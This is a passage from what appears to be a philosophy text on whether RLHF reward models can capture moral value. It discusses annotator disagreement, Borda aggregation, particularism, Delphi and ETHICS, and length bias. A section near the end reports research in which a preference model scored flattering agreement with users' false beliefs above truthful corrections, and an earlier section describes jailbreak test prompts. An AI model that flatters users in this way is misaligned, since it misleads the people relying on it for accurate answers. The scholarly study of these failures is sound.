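So far we have treated the annotators as if they were one person. But when 75 of 100 annotators choose A, they might share one set of values and apply it unreliably, or 75 might firmly prefer A while 25 just as firmly prefer B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the hidden types of annotator behind them, and that this would take rankings of three or more answers. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the whole training procedure.)

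Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input. The missing information may concern the act, as when we deleted the consent column from the nurse's table, but it may also concern the person judging. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students about college. Most of its customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the poorer students who need it.

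We can put invented numbers on a case like this. Let A be an answer without the grant information and B an answer with it:

| Annotators | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 40 | 0 | 3 | B |
| Average of all 100 | 0.6 | 1.2 | |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score, but B's average value is twice A's. Now suppose that the 40 who prefer B value it at 1 instead of 3. Everyone still makes the same choices, but B's average value falls to 0.4, so A now has both the higher score and the higher average. No method that looks only at choices can therefore tell which answer has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the order of average values. They also show that the learned order does match the order of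 averages if the variation caused by hidden context follows the same pattern for every option and is reasonably well behaved.

The 60 per cent figure assumes that annotators always choose the option they prefer. If they chose with Bradley-Terry noise instead, the 60 per cent who prefer A would pick it about 73 per cent of the time, and the 40 per cent who prefer B would pick A only about 5 per cent of the time. A would then win about 46 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model would favour B. The strength of the minority's preferences would affect the data because people with stronger preferences make fewer mistakes.

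The average itself assumes that the two groups' values lie on comparable scales. Adding the threes from the group of 40 to the ones from the group of 60 makes sense only if a unit means the same for everybody. If we rescale each person's values to run from 0 to 1, A averages 0.6 and B 0.4. Asking people to choose between gambles would reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's values, but not how that person's unit compares with anyone else's. We may have good reason to think that losing a grant matters more to a poor student than a tedious paragraph does to a rich one, but that reason comes from what we know about their lives and from a view about whose interests count, neither of which is in the comparisons.

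With more than two options, training ranks them by Borda count, which is based on how often each option beats the others. This happens because, at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals the actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a network that can give each option any score, so real reward models follow it only approximately.

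*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Counting each colour's wins in all the pairwise comparisons gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two, so the order of red and blue depends on whether the list includes a colour that nobody ranks first. The three could also make blue win by falsely claiming to prefer green to red, which would give blue 6, green 5 and red 4.

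Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem: language models tend to produce many slightly different versions of the same answer. Each version counts as a separate option, so the scores can depend on how many paraphrases of an answer the sample contains. They also note that the Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average".

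Developers can change the rule without meaning to. Before training, they often replace the annotators' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise contests each option wins. Blue wins two, red wins one and green wins none, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the winner from red to blue. The way developers collect the labels also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

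How far the Borda winner's average value can fall below the best option's again depends on noise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds no limit to the shortfall when people's choices are noiseless. When choices are noisy, the best option's average is at most ((β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β))² times the Borda winner's, where β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. This bound is about 1.17 for β = 1 and about 25 for β = 10.

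Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on real data. They used a public dataset in which half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and honest, and half record which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4 per cent of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7 per cent, and the one trained on both in 25.1 per cent. They also trained models to learn a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of the range. The best version reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness.

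That looks like an improvement, but the data did not justify it. Judging an answer by its lowest scores gives more weight to whichever standard it fails, and on another question this might let a few hostile annotators veto a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists average value, values specific to a subgroup or a person, and robust aggregates as possible targets, and leaves open which one developers should aim at. Collecting more comparisons might help developers reach the target they choose, but wouldn't determine which one they should choose.

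### The linking argument

These results suggest a general argument against reading a reward model's score as a moral value:

1. The data are facts about people's choices.
2. Getting from facts about people's choices to conclusions about what is good requires a linking principle.
3. Training neither supplies nor explains such a principle.
4. Nothing else explains it.
5. An unexplained principle cannot justify a conclusion.
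6. Therefore, reading the score as a moral value is unjustified.

The conclusion is about justification, so it would hold even if the model happened to rank every case correctly. Synthetic naturalists reject premise 4, brutalists reject premise 5, and some anti-realists reject premise 2. Only the first three premises bear on how reward models work.

Premise 1 holds even when annotators are answering moral questions. If Ann thinks it would be wrong for the nurse to walk on, and so picks the ending in which the nurse stops, she has made a moral judgement. But the dataset records only that she picked that ending, which would be just as true if she were mistaken about the nurse. The data may not even reflect settled judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how much each annotator's answers varied within a theme with how much they would have varied at random. Most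 annotators were clearly more consistent than chance, so their answers are not mere noise. But consistency varied continuously across annotators, so a developer who wants to exclude unreliable ones has to choose a cut-off.

Premise 2 requires only that the same choices be compatible with different conclusions about what is good, not a general doctrine about "is" and "ought". If 75 per cent of annotators choose A, then A may be better, or most annotators may share a prejudice in its favour. If 60 per cent choose A and 40 per cent choose B, the average may favour either. Drawing one conclusion rather than another requires assumptions that the choices don't contain. For a reward model, these would include the assumptions that people's choices mostly express their considered judgements, that win rates are a good way of combining those judgements, and that the combined judgement is a guide to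 what is good.

Even a modest principle, such as "What most annotators prefer is usually better", links a natural feature to a moral one. A naturalist who identifies being good with being what informed people would choose also needs that identity to draw a moral conclusion from the data, and needs some reason to think the annotators were informed. Spizzirri makes the stronger claim that assuming human values take the form of a utility function is already a normative commitment. This seems right if a developer holds that one number captures everything that matters about an act, but it is less convincing if the developer only wants to predict which ending people will pick, since a number can predict that well whatever the structure of human values.

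As for premise 3, suppose a clerk accidentally swaps the labels "chosen" and "rejected" throughout a dataset. The trained model predicts the swapped labels on new cases as accurately as the original would have predicted the correct ones, but it gives higher scores to what the annotators rejected. We would want to correct the labels because we think that what people prefer is a better guide to what is good than what they reject. We brought that belief to the training, since the procedure treats both datasets alike.

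Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, place learning from human feedback at the far end of a spectrum, among methods with "no direct statement of any moral principle". Knoks and Slavkovik object that the standard approach lets people train a system without asking whether the information they provide is suitable. They add that such a system can offer no real justification for its decisions beyond having maximised the reward.

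Training applies the Borda count in the sense that the scores come out in that order, but this doesn't justify the principle we need, that the option with the highest win rate is morally best. Sorting options by win rate gives us no reason to believe that principle, just as adding up the nurse's working hours doesn't show that longer hours are better.

A more promising reply is that developers can deliberately build moral principles into the process. For example, they might remove examples of cruelty from the data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that the machine's norms then come from the trainers' ethical principles rather than from observed human values, and that the trainers should state and defend those principles. Developers might also write a list of principles, often called a constitution, and train a model to follow it. Halpern and colleagues remark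 that the same problem then arises for the principles, because the list is produced by combining people's preferences about principles, and someone still has to decide what to do when two principles conflict.

If the constitution of such a system contains the sentence "It is permissible to break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm", the developers have supplied a bridge principle. They may have excellent grounds for it, but those grounds would have to come from moral argument. Training can make a model follow the sentence in many new cases, and even recite a defence of it, whether or not the sentence is true.

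## Whether the pattern in moral verdicts can be learned from cases

Suppose we know the correct verdicts for seven of the eight rows in the table of the nurse's three features, and we want the eighth. Exactly two of the 256 possible functions fit all seven verdicts. One returns "permissible" for the last row and the other returns "wrong", so the seven verdicts alone don't determine the eighth. We have to favour some functions over others. We might assume, for instance, that an act which is permissible when it breaks a promise would still be permissible if it broke none. In the top row, the nurse permissibly breaks her promise to help a man who accepts help. On our assumption, she could also permissibly help him if she had promised nothing, which gives us the verdict for a row we have never seen.

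Anyone who learns from cases needs assumptions of this kind, and they lead to correct verdicts only if morality has a pattern that fits them. Strong supervenience doesn't guarantee such a pattern, because an endless list of complete descriptions, each with its own verdict, would satisfy it. Some philosophers think that moral verdicts have no pattern in natural terms beyond such a list, or at least need not have one. If they are right, a model trained on natural descriptions of cases may have no general pattern to learn.

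### Shapelessness and particularism

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defines the shapelessness thesis as the claim that the actions a moral concept correctly applies to have no natural "shape", or commonality. For example, some acts of killing, lying and harming are wrong, but on this view no natural property, such as reducing happiness, unites them.

The idea draws heavily on John McDowell's essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". McDowell holds that, given a long list of wrong acts described without any moral words, there may be "no way, expressible at the level supervened upon", to group just those acts together. Someone who had only the natural descriptions could study the list for years and still be unable to tell whether a new act belonged on it. A person who understands the word "wrong" can apply it to new cases because she sees the point of classing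 those acts together.

This could mean either that the meaning of "wrong" contains no natural description or, more strongly, that wrong acts have no natural unity at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that, on the weaker claim, someone who knew which acts were wrong might later discover what they had in common, much as chemists did with samples of water. The stronger claim rules this out, but the entry expresses doubt that anyone could settle whether it is true just by reflecting on moral concepts.

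Moral particularists, who deny that morality rests on principles, often accept shapelessness. The best-known of them, Jonathan Dancy, argues from what he calls holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, we usually have a reason to make a remark if it would be funny, but we may not if it is also offensive. Similarly, if the nurse had promised to help a friend burgle a house, keeping her word might not count in favour of the burglary. Our assumption about promises would then mislead us, because an act that was permissible when it broke this promise might be wrong if it kept it.

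Holism is compatible with there being a pattern, because context might change the force of a reason in regular ways that a principle could include. One reading of Kant combines holism with a rule that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act whenever the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply were being non-malicious pleasure, it would be no accident that the value of pleasure varies with whether it is malicious.

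Margaret Little's version of particularism allows more structure. She and Mark Lance defend generalisations that hold under privileged conditions and have exceptions elsewhere. For example, lying is wrong, but not in a game where deception is part of the fun. A learner could judge many cases correctly with such generalisations, provided she could also learn to recognise the exceptions.

Selim Berker attributes to particularists a view that poses a more serious obstacle to learning. A combinatorial function takes all the reasons in a situation, and the direction in which each counts, and returns the overall verdict. Berker thinks particularists must say that nobody could write this function down in finite terms. He objects that this makes it unclear what "counting in favour" means, since we can no longer say what difference a favourable reason makes to the verdict. He argues that particularists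 who concede a finite function would be committed to many exceptionless principles.

Some particularists can accept that conclusion. The cautious version of particularism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* allows that there may be some moral principles and denies only that moral thought depends on having a suitable supply of them. Someone who holds this view could accept that a machine might find a pattern that good judges never use.

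### The argument from finite learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with the way in which moral judgements respond to new information. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. We learn that breaking it saved a life, and decide that she acted rightly after all. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original judgement. Natural facts seem to be guiding us throughout. Put together, their arguments against shapelessness run roughly as follows:

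1. People learn a moral word from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that they have latched on to something that the examples and the new cases have in common.
4. Moral words apply because of how things are naturally, so what the cases have in common must be natural.
5. Therefore moral verdicts have a natural pattern, though it may be very complicated.

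The pattern need not be a single shared feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games seem to have nothing in common beyond being games. Chess and tennis have a winner, tennis and a game of catch use a ball, and catch and make-believe both go on without a score. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four satisfy one condition, that of having a winner, using a ball or going on without a score. Such a condition is interesting only if it does more than list the cases, and Tsu grants that, read charitably, their reply means a condition of that kind.

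The premise about the best explanation has drawn the most criticism. Jay Garfield argues that finite learners could pick up a pattern only if it were fairly short and clear, and that it would then be puzzling that nobody has stated it, even for games. But people can use a pattern without being able to state it. Most people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to give the rule it breaks. Tsu fairly asks how anyone learns a complicated pattern that they can't put into words. Neural networks now provide one explanation, though people may not learn in the same way.

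Other critics offer rival explanations of how we judge new cases. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds more quickly than they do penguins, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples rather than check for a feature that all birds share. John Horty proposes that we learn defaults, such as "birds fly", and what defeats them. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, also denies that learning from instances requires a kind of similarity that only believers in principles can accept.

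These explanations may well be correct, but they support shapelessness less than they seem to. If we classify an act by how closely it resembles some typical wrong acts, then that resemblance is a pattern a learner can apply to new cases. A limited set of defaults and exceptions is also such a pattern. Neither gives us a feature shared by every wrong act, and Tsu thinks that is enough to preserve shapelessness. But a value function needs only some finite rule that gets new cases right, so a version of shapelessness that allows for prototypes and defaults is no obstacle to it.

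The premise that moral words apply to things because of their natural features is also more complicated than it looks. Jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and chemistry, yet we call both "jade" and nothing else. Tsu concludes that we can apply a word consistently to things that are naturally very different. But "jadeite or nephrite" is a short condition that any gemmologist can learn. The example would be more troubling if there were a million kinds of jade. Tsu makes a better point by asking how to measure similarity, since jadeite and nephrite are alike on some measures and unlike on others. Wrong acts may likewise seem to have a natural pattern or no natural pattern, depending on which natural features we compare.

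### A shared sensibility

McDowell explains how we go on to apply a concept to new cases by saying that competent speakers share a "form of life". They find the same things outrageous or funny, and they see the same similarities. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who puts on colourful costumes and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer may recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch the dance several times and notice everything the performances have in common, yet have no idea why it counts as piety. On this view, pious acts are united by how people with a certain upbringing respond to them, and they need not have anything else in common.

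This explains why speakers agree about new cases, but it doesn't make their agreement patternless. People who share the sensibility have finite brains. If a person's brain responds in a regular way to what she sees and reads, then some rule leads from natural descriptions of cases to her verdicts, and her brain carries out that rule. The rule might look bizarre to an outsider, and there might be no simpler way to state it than to describe the whole brain. But it would not be an endless list, and another finite system could in principle approximate it.

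So the appeal to sensibility moves the pattern from the acts to the people who judge them. This matters for the premise that people apply moral words correctly to new cases, because we can directly observe only that they apply them as other competent speakers do. People who shared a prejudice would also agree with one another. Members of a community that despised left-handed people could learn to call them "unclean" from a few examples, and extend the word to strangers without hesitation. Their word would follow a natural pattern, but nobody would have the defect they thought it described. Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a good argument that moral judgements follow a learnable pattern. To reach the same conclusion about moral facts, they must also assume that those judgements are mostly correct.

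All this is consistent with McDowell's claim that someone outside the form of life need not be able to group the cases. But the claim suggests an experiment. We could give examples to something that shares none of our feelings and see whether it can predict our verdicts on cases it hasn't seen.

### Networks that predict verdicts

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried a small version of this experiment in 2006, with the debate about particularism in mind. He trained a simple neural network on short descriptions of killing or allowing someone to die, such as one person killing another in self-defence, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. He gave the network no moral principles, but it classified most of the cases he had held back as he would have done. Guarini was more doubtful that a system could revise its verdicts without principles, since people often revise theirs by comparing two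 cases that differ in one respect and asking whether the difference matters. The cases were few, their vocabulary was tiny, and the labels came from Guarini's judgements alone, so the result shows only that a network can learn a pattern in moral verdicts on a small scale.

Language models made it possible to test this on cases described in ordinary prose. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, a model reads about something the narrator did and predicts whether people would find it clearly wrong. The researchers left out cases their labellers disagreed on. They also made a harder test from examples that models could not easily solve using superficial cues.

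The model with the best average in the experiments, a version of a network called ALBERT, classified about 85 per cent of the ordinary commonsense cases correctly but only 59 per cent of the harder ones, where guessing would score 50. In the justice part, closely related cases were grouped, and the model earned credit for a group only if it got every case right. It did so for about 60 per cent of the ordinary groups and 38 per cent of the harder ones, while guessing would succeed one time in sixteen with four yes-or-no cases in a group. Both justice scores are therefore good evidence of a pattern, but the drop on the harder cases suggests that some of what the model had learned was about wording.

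Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, was much larger. They trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, including material from ETHICS. Human raters accepted about 92 per cent of the model's answers, compared with about 52 per cent for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model without such training. Delphi could also follow the kind of reversal that Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that killing a bear to please your child is wrong.

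But people who tried Delphi's public demonstration found that it approved of genocide if it made everybody happy. Adding a pleasant consequence usually makes an act sound better, and Delphi seems to have extended that pattern to a case where people wouldn't. The version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 describes Delphi more modestly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. It reports that Delphi generalised better than off-the-shelf language models but had limited awareness of other cultures and was prone to social biases.

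These results count against the idea that moral verdicts are patternless. If each verdict were independent of the rest, training a model on some of them would not raise its accuracy on the others above chance. The results are weaker evidence against McDowell, because a language model isn't much of an outsider. It has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who share the form of life, and that writing is full of praise and blame. The test cases also contain words like "cheat" and "betray", which are already partly evaluative. A cleaner test would describe the cases in purely natural terms and use a learner with no previous exposure to moral opinions. Guarini's network comes closer to that than Delphi does, but its cases involve only killing and allowing to die, which are a small part of morality.

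More recent tests examine how verdicts change when something trivial changes. In a 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave the same moral dilemmas to people and to several chatbots. The chatbots favoured doing nothing over acting more than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". For example, a model that answered "no" to both "Should the nurse stop?" and "Should the nurse walk on?" would be inconsistent, because the two questions should get opposite answers.

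Also in 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released MoReBench, which examines reasoning as well as verdicts. It has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts for what a good answer should mention or avoid. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they met these criteria. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact scores are out of date. The methods are still useful because a model could match people's verdicts on familiar cases but fail when the wording changes or someone asks for its reasons.

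### Reward models with stated features

An ordinary reward model assigns a number to a text without showing which features made the difference. In 2023 Dongyoung Go and colleagues proposed compositional preference models, an attempt to make the features explicit that brings the model closer to the table we began with. A language model first rates each answer on features that people can understand, such as whether it is factual or easy to follow. A simple statistical model then learns from people's choices how much weight to give each rating. The weights are the same for every request, which Dancy would call atomism. If factual accuracy counts in favour of one answer, it counts in favour of all of them, and by the same amount.

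ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues released in 2024, lets the weights vary. It predicts ratings on 19 dimensions, including helpfulness, correctness and safety, and a second component sets the weight of each based on the request. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. For a question about cooking, the weights might be 0.8 and 0.2, which gives A a total of 0.76 and B a total of 0.58. For a question about poisons, they might be 0.3 and 0.7, and B would have the higher total, 0.78 to 0.41.

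(These figures are invented, but ArmoRM does the same kind of arithmetic.) A feature's importance depends on the context, as holists say it should, but a finite rule fixes how. Apart from a correction for wordiness, the weights can't be negative, so a feature can lose all its importance but never count against an answer. A holist who thinks a joke at a funeral is worse for being funny would want a more flexible rule. There is no technical obstacle to building one, so holism by itself doesn't make moral verdicts impossible to learn.

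Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME* (short for "modelled ethics"), use no human preferences. They object that programmers usually set rewards by trial and error, with no clear reason to penalise a medical drone 10 points for a delay rather than 50. They instead calculate the reward from a mathematical model that experts in the field already use. For a drone carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, they take the patient's chance of survival after t minutes to be 0.549 × t^−0.584. This gives about 55 per cent after one minute, 21 per cent after five and 14 per cent after ten, so the first few minutes of delay reduce the chance of survival far more than later ones.

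They tested the method on simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid. One drone carried a defibrillator, another dropped aid after a disaster, and a third had to cross a game reserve without scaring the animals. For each task they built five grids and compared their reward function with five that a programmer had set by hand, which makes 90 experiments. In the game reserve, their method caused no disturbance on any grid, while the hand-set rewards often led the drone to frighten wildlife. In the disaster task, it relieved more total damage than the average hand-set reward on four of the five grids, though the best hand-set reward sometimes beat it. In the defibrillator task, it only equalled the best hand-set reward, perhaps because rewarding the drone for arriving quickly is enough for that task.

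The comparison favours the new method, because Rigley and colleagues measured success largely with the same models that generated the rewards. In the disaster task, for example, both the reward and the measure of success come from formulas that use an area's wealth, size and population to predict deaths, people affected and financial damage. The experiment shows that a drone can follow a detailed model more consistently than a programmer's guesses, but not that the model measures what matters. Rigley and colleagues multiply the three predictions together on the assumption that they are equally important, and no disaster statistics could establish that a financial loss matters as much as a death. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't replace moral philosophy.

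Relying on stated features also brings back the problem of incomplete descriptions, since no choice of weights can make up for a feature that nobody listed. Tennant and colleagues note that explicit rules can miss preferences that people find hard to formulate, and that systems that learn from examples may pick these up. They also warn that purely learned systems offer no guarantees. Someone who wants the advantages of both approaches might let a model learn freely and then try to find out which features it, or the people who trained it, were responding to.

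Rajiv Movva and colleagues published a method for doing this in 2025. They apply a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents complicated data with a few active features at a time, to pairs of answers that people have compared. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a statistical model estimates how much it affects people's choices. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what an ordinary, opaque reward model could predict.

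The features differed between groups. Reddit users, for example, liked jokes and informality, while annotators in some other datasets marked answers down for them. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the harmful examples, the resulting model did 37 per cent better on safety with no loss in general performance. This is impressive evidence that human choices have a natural shape, at least in these datasets. But the researchers did not learn from the votes that the toxic answers were worse, because the votes favoured those answers and the researchers overruled them.

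### Length and flattery

A model may also learn a pattern that fits its examples but is wrong. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make this point. In Tsu's version, a thing is grue if it looks green when someone examines it up to today, or blue when someone examines it later. Every green emerald anyone has seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Reward models face a more ordinary version of this problem. Careful answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so a preference for care and a preference for length will fit many of the same comparisons. The two preferences lead to different rankings when another model learns to produce long, careless answers.

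In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues measured how the length of answers affects scores on AlpacaEval, a test in which one language model judges the answers of others. They varied only whether they asked a single model to be concise or wordy, and its win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent. After a statistical correction for length, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The judge was a general-purpose language model, not a reward model, but developers use both to stand in for human raters.

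Flattery is harder to correct for. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied the preference model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They gave it questions from users who believed something false. The model scored an answer that agreed with the user higher than a short truthful correction 95 per cent of the time. A truthful answer that was also friendly and explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable one, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher about 45 per cent of the time.

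People's choices are partly responsible when reward models score flattery highly. Sharma and colleagues had a language model label 23 features in about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Using only those labels, a simple statistical model correctly predicted people's choices in about 71 per cent of new pairs. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the features that made an answer more likely to be chosen. So a reward model that scores flattery highly may be predicting its raters' choices quite accurately. More accurate prediction would not remove this fault, because a perfect predictor of raters who like flattery would also score it highly.

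Anyone who calls flattery "irrelevant" has already assumed something about what makes an answer good. In the data, agreeing with the user raises an answer's score, and so does being accurate. Both are natural patterns, and a finite learner can pick up either. A model trained on the judgements of the Pennsylvania legislators who voted to deny Black men suffrage could have predicted their votes on similar bills, perhaps very well, and a sparse autoencoder might have extracted race as the decisive feature. The model's success would have shown that the legislators' judgements followed a pattern a machine could learn, but it would have given no reason to think they had voted rightly.

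## How synthetic naturalism would explain the link

Synthetic naturalists think that we find out which natural property wrongness is by inquiry, not from the meanings of words. They can say that the Pennsylvania legislators were mistaken about something natural, much as doctors can misjudge an illness. In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore published an argument that many readers took to rule out every view of this kind.

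### Moore's open question

Moore's argument, in *Principia Ethica*, relies on a test for whether a claim is true by definition. We turn "All bachelors are unmarried" into the question "Given that he is a bachelor, is he unmarried?" Anyone who understands the words can see that the answer is yes, so the question is closed. "Given that this is pleasant, is it good?" is different, because someone can understand it perfectly and still reasonably wonder. In its usual modern form the argument continues like this:

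1. If "good" meant the same as "pleasant", the question whether pleasant things are good would be closed.
2. That question is open.
3. Therefore "good" does not mean the same as "pleasant".
4. The same goes for every other natural term.
5. Therefore goodness is not a natural property.

The last step draws a conclusion about properties from a claim about words, and the example of water shows why that is a mistake. "Is this glass of H₂O a glass of water?" is an open question for anyone who hasn't studied chemistry, yet "H₂O" and "water" name the same substance. Synthetic naturalists can therefore accept every step through step 4 and still reject the conclusion.

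Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Moore tried only a handful of definitions. If "good" had exactly one correct definition, all the others would fail, so someone who believed in the correct one would expect a long run of failures.

Derek Parfit revived the argument in 2011. He argued that if a moral claim and a natural claim state the same fact, saying so should be trivial, yet claims about which natural things are good are not trivial. Naturalists reply that "Water is H₂O" was also informative. This answers the charge of triviality, but naturalists still need to explain how people pick out goodness before they know what it is. People could pick out water before they knew any chemistry because they knew it as the clear liquid in rivers and wells.

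### Identity and constitution

Suppose that wrongness is some natural property N. Then "Whatever has N is wrong" refers to the same property twice, so no law is needed to connect wrongness with N. Similarly, we don't need a law of nature to explain why Mark Twain was always as tall as Samuel Clemens, because they were the same person. Supervenience follows from the identity, since acts that are alike in every natural respect are alike in whether they have N. We can still ask what evidence supports the identity, but that question is about our grounds for believing it, not about why wrongness and N go together.

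David Brink, who helped develop this kind of naturalism at Cornell University in the 1980s, prefers a looser relation. *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism* (Yasenchuk 1995) sets out his distinctions. Suppose a basic property G actually realises a higher-level property F. If nothing else could have realised F, then F is identical to G. If something else could have, G only constitutes F. Brink uses "supervenes" only where G produces F by natural law, which is narrower than the sense we have been using.

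Health is a good example of constitution. Certain facts about cells and organs make a human body healthy, but an alien with a quite different biology could be healthy too, so health can't be identical to any fact about human cells. The physical facts that make something good seem to vary at least as much, since a kept promise and a nourishing meal can both be good but have little in common physically.

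Brink also rejects what he calls the semantic test of properties, on which one property can be identical to another, or constitute it, only if the meanings of the words guarantee this. The test would rule out too much, such as historians' claim that the First World War consisted of certain battles and campaigns, since nobody could work out the list from the meaning of "First World War".

Constitution leaves more to explain than identity does. If the facts about the nurse constitute the rightness of her act without being identical to rightness, we can ask why they constitute rightness and not something else. We can answer the same question about health because we know that a healthy body fights infection, heals and has energy, and physiology shows how these particular cells make that possible. A naturalist who follows Brink therefore has to say what goodness does before showing that certain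 natural facts do it.

### Boyd's cluster of human goods

Richard Boyd, another of the Cornell group, proposed such an account in his 1988 essay "How to Be a Moral Realist". People's needs include food, medical care, friendship, cooperation with others and some control over their own lives. Meeting one of these needs in moderation tends to help with the others. Someone with friends is more likely to get help when she is ill, and someone in good health finds it easier to work with other people. Social arrangements such as mutual respect and access to education strengthen these connections. Boyd identifies moral goodness with this cluster of goods and the mechanisms that hold it together. On his view, an act is good to the extent that it fosters the goods or the mechanisms.

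On this account, the nurse's act is good partly because it protects the stranger's health and partly because it sustains the expectation that strangers will help. It also does some damage, because it weakens people's reliance on each other's word, which is one of the mechanisms. Ross thought the nurse owed her friend some amends, and Boyd's account explains this naturally, since an apology helps to repair that reliance.

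The account depends on the empirical claim that health, friendship and independence support one another. If they didn't, there would be no cluster for "good" to refer to. But stable clusters aren't always good. The wealth, leisure and honour of slave owners also supported one another, with the help of laws and militias. Boyd's cluster excludes the slave owners' cluster because it concerns the needs of human beings generally, but a critic can ask why everyone's needs belong in it. Boyd's reply would depend partly on his theory that "good" refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word.

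### What Lonnie would want if he knew more

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, begins with what is good for one person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make his condition worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, circumstances and history, and reasons about means and ends without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

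Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want himself to seek if he were about to be in Lonnie's position, rather than what he wants for himself now. For example, Lonnie-Plus doesn't need more information because he already has all of it, but Lonnie could use some. Something is good for Lonnie if it would satisfy an interest that this procedure identifies.

Railton adds that the facts about Lonnie's body and situation, not Lonnie-Plus's wishes, make the fluids good. Those facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus would wish. He compares this with radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might put the chance of a certain rate of decay at one in five, but her estimate only reflects the chance, which the laws of physics determine.

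This helps with the worry that advice should depend on our interests, not create them. It also raises a question found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: if the advice doesn't make a certain set of natural facts count as good for Lonnie, what does? An identity theorist can say that being good for him consists in those facts. But then the adviser is a way of finding out which facts they are, and we need a reason to trust this adviser over others.

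So far this concerns only what is good for a person, which even a moral sceptic could accept. For moral rightness, Railton asks what would be rational, again with full information, if everyone's interests counted equally. This requires comparisons between people, which he proposes to make by asking whether it would matter more to me to have this interest satisfied if I were A or that one if I were B. For the college chatbot, we would ask whether it would matter more to avoid a tedious paragraph as a rich student or to learn about a grant as a poor one. Railton has to assume that informed people would give fairly stable answers, which he admits is a strong assumption.

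### The data a learner would need

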